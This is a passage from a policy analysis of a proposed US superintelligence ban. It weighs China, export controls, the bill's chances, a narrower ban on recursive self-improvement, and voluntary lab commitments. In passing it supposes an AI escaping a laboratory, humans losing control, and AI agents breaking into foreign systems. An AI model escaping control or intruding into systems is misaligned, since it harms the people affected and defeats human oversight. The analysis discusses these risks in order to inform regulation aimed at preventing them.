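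The example of the company in the Emirates comes from ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, in which Leahy and Alfour warned that American companies would respond to a ban on new data centres by building them in countries such as the UAE or China. Sanders's March bill would have imposed such a ban. Companies would find it harder to escape the Act by building abroad, because it also covers the people who pay for the work. Congress could close most of the remaining gap by applying the ban to American citizens and companies everywhere, as it does with the law against bribing foreign officials.

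### The tools for use abroad

The sponsors want to stop superintelligence "anywhere in the world", according to the September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Export controls are the strongest tool they list. American licensing rules already cover some chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can block a sale from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer. Coordination with allies matters because other countries control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch government, for example, has kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

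Export controls also have support in both parties. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen are among the cosponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports* bill, which would require a licence to export certain chips. President Trump has been less consistent. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By July 2026 his nominee to run export controls was promising to keep advanced technology away from the military programmes of America's adversaries, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

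The U.S. government has more direct power over American models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that government action took two of the most capable ones offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The government can evidently cut off customers abroad who use an American company's servers, but it has no such power over a Chinese model running on Chinese servers.

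Diplomacy depends on the president even more than export controls do. Congress can declare that the United States seeks a treaty and tell two departments to work on it, but it can't make a president agree to one.

### The objections to going first

Marcus objected that the ban was "unilateral" as well as too broad. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, expanded on the first objection in a statement from ITIF (2026) on the day of the announcement. He said China would not stop just because the United States did, and argued that the Act would give Beijing a "strategic advantage" while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

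Castro combined two objections that need different answers. Losing the American lead matters most if a country can use a superintelligence for its own ends. If nobody can control such a system, a country gains very little by building it first. Sanders and Casar can give the same answer to Trump, who told the United Nations that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, according to Roll Call.

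Castro's point about the underlying risks is harder for them to answer, because it holds even if they are right about the danger. A superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou would threaten Americans as much as one from San Francisco. Castro considered many of the worst risks speculative and wanted safety research to continue alongside development.

Some supporters of a worldwide ban share part of his concern. Leahy and Alfour think a country should ban superintelligence even if it acts alone, because an uncontrollable system threatens that country's own government. But they oppose one-sided limits on what they call precursors, the tools and resources needed to build superintelligence. These include computing power and current AI systems, which armies, scientists and companies also rely on. They think giving these up alone would be "unilateral disarmament".

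By this reasoning, the Act's permanent ban is sound, but its pause is a mistake because it would stop American companies from training models far short of superintelligence. Its ban on today's models with dangerous traits would also be a mistake.

Leahy and Alfour prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that early signatories are not bound alone. This condition can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named countries to ratify it and has never entered into force.

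### The reasons to go first anyway

American companies make the strongest models, so an American law would apply to most of the work that the signatories of the open letters wanted to stop. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in Britain are also seeking a ban. Laws in the United States and Britain would cover nearly every leading laboratory outside China.

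A domestic ban could also make an American proposal for a mutual halt more believable to China. If American companies were still racing to build superintelligence, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the proposal was meant to preserve the American lead. A law already banning that work in the United States would be evidence of good faith, because the country would have given up its own pursuit before China agreed to do the same.

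Biological weapons offer a precedent that both sides can use. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and this helped produce a treaty banning them, which the two countries signed in 1972. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

The Act is also an odd bargaining offer, because China would get the American halt whether or not it gave anything in return. The pause could also end while the two countries were still negotiating a joint one, because it would last only until the new department was ready. Sanders and Casar could have tied the American pause to a Chinese one, for example by letting the department extend it for as long as China observed a matching pause.

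Casar replied to the companies that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary limits based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument against self-regulation. The United States did not wait for a treaty before it regulated medicines or aircraft, and a domestic law could protect Americans from hacking by American AI agents whatever China did. The comparison with other industries is weaker for superintelligence, because a badly tested drug sold only in another country harms few Americans, while an uncontrolled superintelligence built there might harm everyone.

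### How much depends on China's response

People who agree about China can still disagree about the Act, because an American ban could raise both the chance that China builds superintelligence first and the chance that nobody builds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a race over the next ten years the United States has a 60% chance of building it first, China has a 30% chance, and there is a 10% chance that nobody builds it. Under an American ban, China's chance rises to 60%, because it has more time, and the chance that nobody builds it rises to 40%.

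The results then depend on how likely the builder is to lose control. The table uses 90% and 0.01%, roughly the estimates Tegmark and Ball gave, although they were describing slightly different events.

| Outcome | Race, at 90% | US ban, at 90% | Race, at 0.01% | US ban, at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | 81% | 54% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| The US controls a superintelligence | 6% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
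| China controls a superintelligence | 3% | 6% | 30% | 60% |
| Nobody builds one | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

If Tegmark's figure is right, the ban would cut the chance of disaster by 27 percentage points and raise the chance of Chinese dominance by three points. If Ball's is right, the ban would give China a 60% chance of dominance and barely reduce the chance of disaster.

Now suppose China were 90% likely to build superintelligence despite the ban. At Tegmark's odds, the chance of losing control would stay at 81%, and the United States would have given up its own small chance of success. Even someone very afraid of superintelligence should therefore want to know whether an American ban would stop or delay China from building it. But a race may itself make disaster more likely by leaving developers less time for safety work, in which case a ban could help even if China eventually built superintelligence.

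### The laboratory heads' conditional offers

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar position in February. He was "absolutely in favor of trying" a slowdown, provided that other countries joined in. In March the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited both remarks as support for the data centre moratorium.

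The Act would meet only part of the conditions set by Hassabis and Amodei. It would bind every large American developer at once, which no laboratory could do alone, so none would lose customers or staff to an American rival by stopping. But it could not assure either man that Chinese companies had stopped.

A conditional offer also requires no action until somebody meets the condition. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was urging tighter export controls and a longer American lead. That is consistent with Amodei's offer, since a company with a bigger lead can slow down for longer before anyone overtakes it, but a company that mainly wanted to stay ahead would say the same. According to Barrett, technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day the sponsors introduced the bill. That appeal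 again relied on international agreement.

### What would make a one-country ban succeed or fail

#### Whether China needs the American frontier

The ban would fail if Chinese laboratories could reach superintelligence by themselves about as quickly as they can now. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months. If the gap were six months and the pause lasted 18, Chinese laboratories working at their present pace would end the pause a year ahead of where the Americans had stopped.

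But Chinese developers might not keep up that pace. Seth reports that Anthropic blamed the shrinking gap on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can bring a laboratory close to the American frontier but is much less useful for passing it. If Anthropic is right, an American pause would slow China considerably, because Chinese developers would run out of better models to copy. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in blaming copying, and Chinese researchers have made advances of their own.

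#### Whether chip controls hold

An American ban would do more to delay superintelligence if China also lacked the chips to build one. But chip controls become less effective as training methods improve. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training the early language model GPT-2 may have cost around $43,000, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Export controls can therefore delay a determined rival but probably cannot stop one permanently. Because the Act's ban is permanent, it needs a longer-lasting measure, such as an agreement that China accepts and other countries can verify.

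#### Whether Beijing and Washington want an agreement

President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, which began the day the sponsors introduced the Act, was an early test. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Sanders asked Trump to seek limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted only "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call.

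The summit produced none of these. The governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (Holland and Brunnstrom, Reuters, 2026) listed AI among the major differences the leaders had left unresolved.

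Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the new channel might matter more than the trade deals. It could help if an AI agent in one country broke into systems in the other and the victim mistook the intrusion for a government attack. But a government can report every incident promptly and still let its companies build whatever they like.

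The leaders' public positions were far apart, and Xi sounded closer to the sponsors. Mills reported that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard. Xi's phrase does not commit China to anything, and Leahy and Alfour point out that Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, openly aims to build superintelligence. Still, in September the obvious obstacle to talks on a ban was in Washington. The United States has not made China an offer, so the critics' claim that China would never agree is untested.

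The Act would not remove that obstacle. Passing it over Trump's objections would show other governments what Congress wanted, but they would still be negotiating with him until January 2029.

#### Whether other countries provide a forum

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports international governance of AI, which could give the Act's treaty policy a starting point. But shared rules for managing risks would be much weaker than a prohibition, and the UN cannot impose either on the United States or China, which both hold vetoes in the Security Council. Trump rejected global control of AI in his September speech at the UN.

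Governments have so far found it easier to agree on weaker measures. The G20, which includes both countries, favoured working through existing regulators under a non-binding framework, according to the news site Forkast. The Act would create a new department and would need foreign governments to accept binding limits, so its sponsors would be asking for considerably more than the G20 was willing to endorse.

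## Who supports the bill, and could it become law?

People as different as Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton could sign the 2025 Statement because it did not specify how a prohibition would work or whether it should ever end. The Act specifies both, so signing the Statement is poor evidence that someone supports the Act.

### The endorsements

The 3 September release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes only the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar. By 23 September, a number of AI company employees and other experts had signed on, and Fortune quoted two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

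Both men work for companies that the Act would stop from training larger models, which makes their support more striking than a campaigner's. But Scholz stressed that he was not speaking for his employer, and two employees' views are little evidence of what thousands of their colleagues think. Scholz also endorsed slightly less than the Act contains, since he said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future" and the Act's ban is permanent.

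Sanders cites many other people, but mostly for their warnings. In his Senate speech of 2 December, he planned to quote Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction, according to Curi's *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (2026). He also planned to mention Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Those three help to run companies whose largest training runs the Act would halt, and their worry about losing control of AI does not make them supporters of the bill.

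Warnings from less famous researchers aren't necessarily endorsements of the bill either, since someone can share their fears and still prefer a different law. Common Dreams quoted Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, agreeing with a public warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Turner said many researchers believe they are building something that "could kill everyone on the planet". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the present pace "frankly terrifying".

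Bannon is the signatory whose position on the Act is hardest to predict. He and Sanders both attended a conference on AI in Washington in mid-September, and Axios notes that they have allied against data centres. But to support the Act, Bannon would have to accept a new Cabinet department, and in 2017 he described one of the Trump administration's aims as the "deconstruction of the administrative state". He could sign the Statement out of fear of superintelligence without setting aside his dislike of federal agencies.

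### Sympathisers who said no

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not describe that approach in the statement Roll Call quotes, but he may want an agreement with China before an American ban, or at least alongside it. In an opinion article on 2 September, the day before the sponsors announced the Act, he called on Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.

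Gary Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter but opposed the bill outright, mainly because the ban was permanent, one-sided and, in his view, too broad.

Other opponents emphasize the benefits of AI. ITIF argued in its 3 September statement that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families, and that banning them "makes no sense" when politicians say they care about affordability. Casar responds that the bill leaves most AI alone. But nobody knows which discoveries will need larger models, so the pause would risk delaying useful ones even if the permanent ban never prevented any.

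### What the polls of 2026 measure

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and the sponsors often treat that unease as support for their bill. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on 8 October, found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data reported in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

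Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) cites two more polls. In Politico's, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their own area, and nearly half of all Americans strongly oppose it.

| Poll | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
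| AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Dissatisfaction with the pace |
| Quinnipiac | 73% are concerned about human survival | Concern |
| Politico | About two in three see at least a moderate risk to humanity | Concern |
| Gallup | 70% oppose AI data centres in their area | Opposition to local construction |

None of these results measures support for a ban. The AP-NORC figure suggests that a slowdown would be popular, but a respondent who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with compulsory testing. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll came closer to measuring support for the Act's position. In that poll, 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but slightly more preferred to wait for proof that it is safe, as the 2025 Statement does.

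In his December speech, Sanders cited votes as well as polls. Voters in the November midterms passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella, and Sanders called this "an unmistakable message". The results clearly show opposition to data centres, but people vote against them because of electricity bills, water and noise, and may have no opinion about superintelligence. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's own groups did poorly.

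### Where the bill stands

S. 5493 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in September and has not moved since, as Gioino reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on 2 December, but no vote followed, and under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare one.

Sanders told the Senate that he might be wrong about the danger but would "rather be safe than sorry". He compared AI with a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes customers sick, both of which the authorities would investigate or shut down. Those comparisons are a better argument for ordinary safety regulation than for a permanent ban, because in both cases officials respond to harm that has already happened.

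The bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets, and it will then get a new number and start again in committee. The sponsors could revise the text to define "most domains", add a reporting exemption for testers or set a deadline for the department.

Democrats will control both chambers by then. The majority party chooses committee chairs and decides which bills reach the floor, so the sponsors should find it much easier to get a hearing. Casar had already asked for hearings as well as passage in an appeal quoted by Common Dreams. Sanders is due to lead the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where he could question AI executives about jobs or children's safety. But his bill is with the Commerce Committee, and if the Senate sends the new version there again, he will need that committee's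 chair to take it up.

#### A Democratic majority is not a majority for the Act

The sponsors come from the left of the party. Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) describes the bill as a priority that progressives want Congress and possible presidential candidates to adopt. Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Roll Call's report on the bill's introduction names only Sanders and Casar as backers in Congress.

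Two Democratic governors who may run for president in 2028 chose milder measures in the same weeks. Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. In Congress, several members have proposed "kill switches", or emergency shutdown mechanisms, for advanced systems. Democrats who want to respond to voters' fears therefore have several options short of a ban.

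#### The votes and the veto

In September, Fortune said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. The Republican majorities will soon be gone, but President Trump is the larger obstacle. He opposes outside control of AI and will be in office until 20 January 2029, 17 days after the next Congress ends.

The Act would need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, unless the Senate changed its rules. If Trump then vetoed it, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives with every member voting. That would require many Republicans as well as nearly every Democrat.

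The usual ways around these obstacles would not help much. The Senate can pass some budget measures by a simple majority, but a rule lets senators strike out provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a ban on superintelligence would be an obvious target. Supporters could instead attach the Act to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. Congress overrode Trump's veto of that bill around New Year 2021, the only override of his first term. Party leaders might accept a short AI provision in the defence bill, but they would be much less likely to risk the bill for a new Cabinet department and an immediate halt to the industry's largest projects.

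The Act as written is therefore very unlikely to become law before 2029. A serious accident could change that, since the summer's break-ins prompted the bill within weeks. In November, outages disrupted banks, air travel and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Sanders suggested that they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns". Trump said he wasn't worried, and his administration denied that the outages were major coordinated cyberattacks. Unless Trump changes his mind, the sponsors' best chance may be to persuade the 2028 candidates, who Sanders said in September have "got to start talking about it now".

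### Casar's narrower bill

Casar seems to have reached a similar conclusion about the votes. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released five days later, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even win Republican support, Reason reported.

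He described the aim more than the contents, and when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Act. The likely differences follow from what he said about the purpose:

| Part of the Act | In the narrower bill? |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that automates AI research | Yes, in some form, since this is its purpose |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Probably not, because Casar wants restrictions "until we have better control" |
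| The other five precursor characteristics | Probably not |
| Pause on training above 10²⁵ operations | Probably not |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence and charters | Probably not, though some agency would have to check compliance |
| Prison terms and dissolution | Unclear |

Republicans who dislike new departments would have less to object to. Casar also has some possible partners, such as Josh Hawley, whose 2025 bill with Richard Blumenthal would have required the Energy Department to report on automated AI development. Even Wang of Meta wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control over "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement, though his wording would still allow a company to design the constraints itself.

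The narrower bill would depend entirely on the Act's least settled idea, AI that can "automate or greatly accelerate" research. A developer whose lawyers found a way around that phrase would escape the narrower bill altogether but would still be subject to the pause in the larger one.

One solution would be to regulate something an inspector can count. Congress could limit the computing power a laboratory gives to AI agents working on new models, or require a person to approve each experiment above a certain size. Laboratories already keep records of who uses their chips. The approval rule would be weaker, because staff could approve hundreds of experiments a day without understanding them.

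How much would such a law slow things down? METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The acceleration is the 0.9 above the old rate. Taking away 80% of it leaves:

1 + (0.2 × 0.9) = 1.18

So if a law removed that assistance and nothing else changed, progress would fall from 1.9 times its earlier rate to about 1.2 times. This figure is rough because METR's estimates ranged widely. It suggests that the narrower bill could prevent a runaway acceleration, but laboratories would still improve their models at least as fast as in early 2025. People who think that pace was already too dangerous would still want the pause.

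### The voluntary alternatives

While the Act sat in committee, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

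Anthropic also acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks so that it could improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. This wait is a very mild version of what Casar wants, since it delays the step in which one model helps to build the next.

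On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

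| | White House accord | Anthropic's delay | OpenAI's proposal | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Companies that signed | Anthropic | Laboratories that agree | Anyone under US jurisdiction |
| **What it asks for** | Safety teams and outside audits | At least six weeks before the next large run | Safeguards before AI passes each limit | Two bans, a pause, then charters |
| **Does development stop?** | No | One stage, briefly | Only at a limit | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations |
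| **Legal penalty** | None | None | None proposed | Prison or dissolution |

Anthropic's six-week delay is the only one of the three voluntary measures that has already stopped anything, but its effect may be very small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, including much of the work that leads to the next model. Anthropic can also end the delay at any time.

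OpenAI's plan comes closest to the 2025 Statement because it makes safety a condition for going further, but it leaves out the public and depends on a measure of capability that competitors would accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at acting without making it better at predicting text. The Act's compute threshold has a similar weakness, since developers can improve a model without using more training compute.

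A law would spare OpenAI the antitrust risk of agreeing with rivals to hold back products, because it could impose the same limit on all of them. It would also address a complaint from JB Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, who told Common Dreams that the country's only protections were "completely voluntary" and that no agency could investigate serious AI incidents.

The accord's audits are probably the easiest of these measures to turn into law. The largest companies have already agreed to hire auditors, and Trump has endorsed the arrangement, so he would find it harder to denounce a bill making audits compulsory than a ban. Sanders and Casar could support such a bill as a first step, but that would also give some of their colleagues a reason not to go on to a ban.
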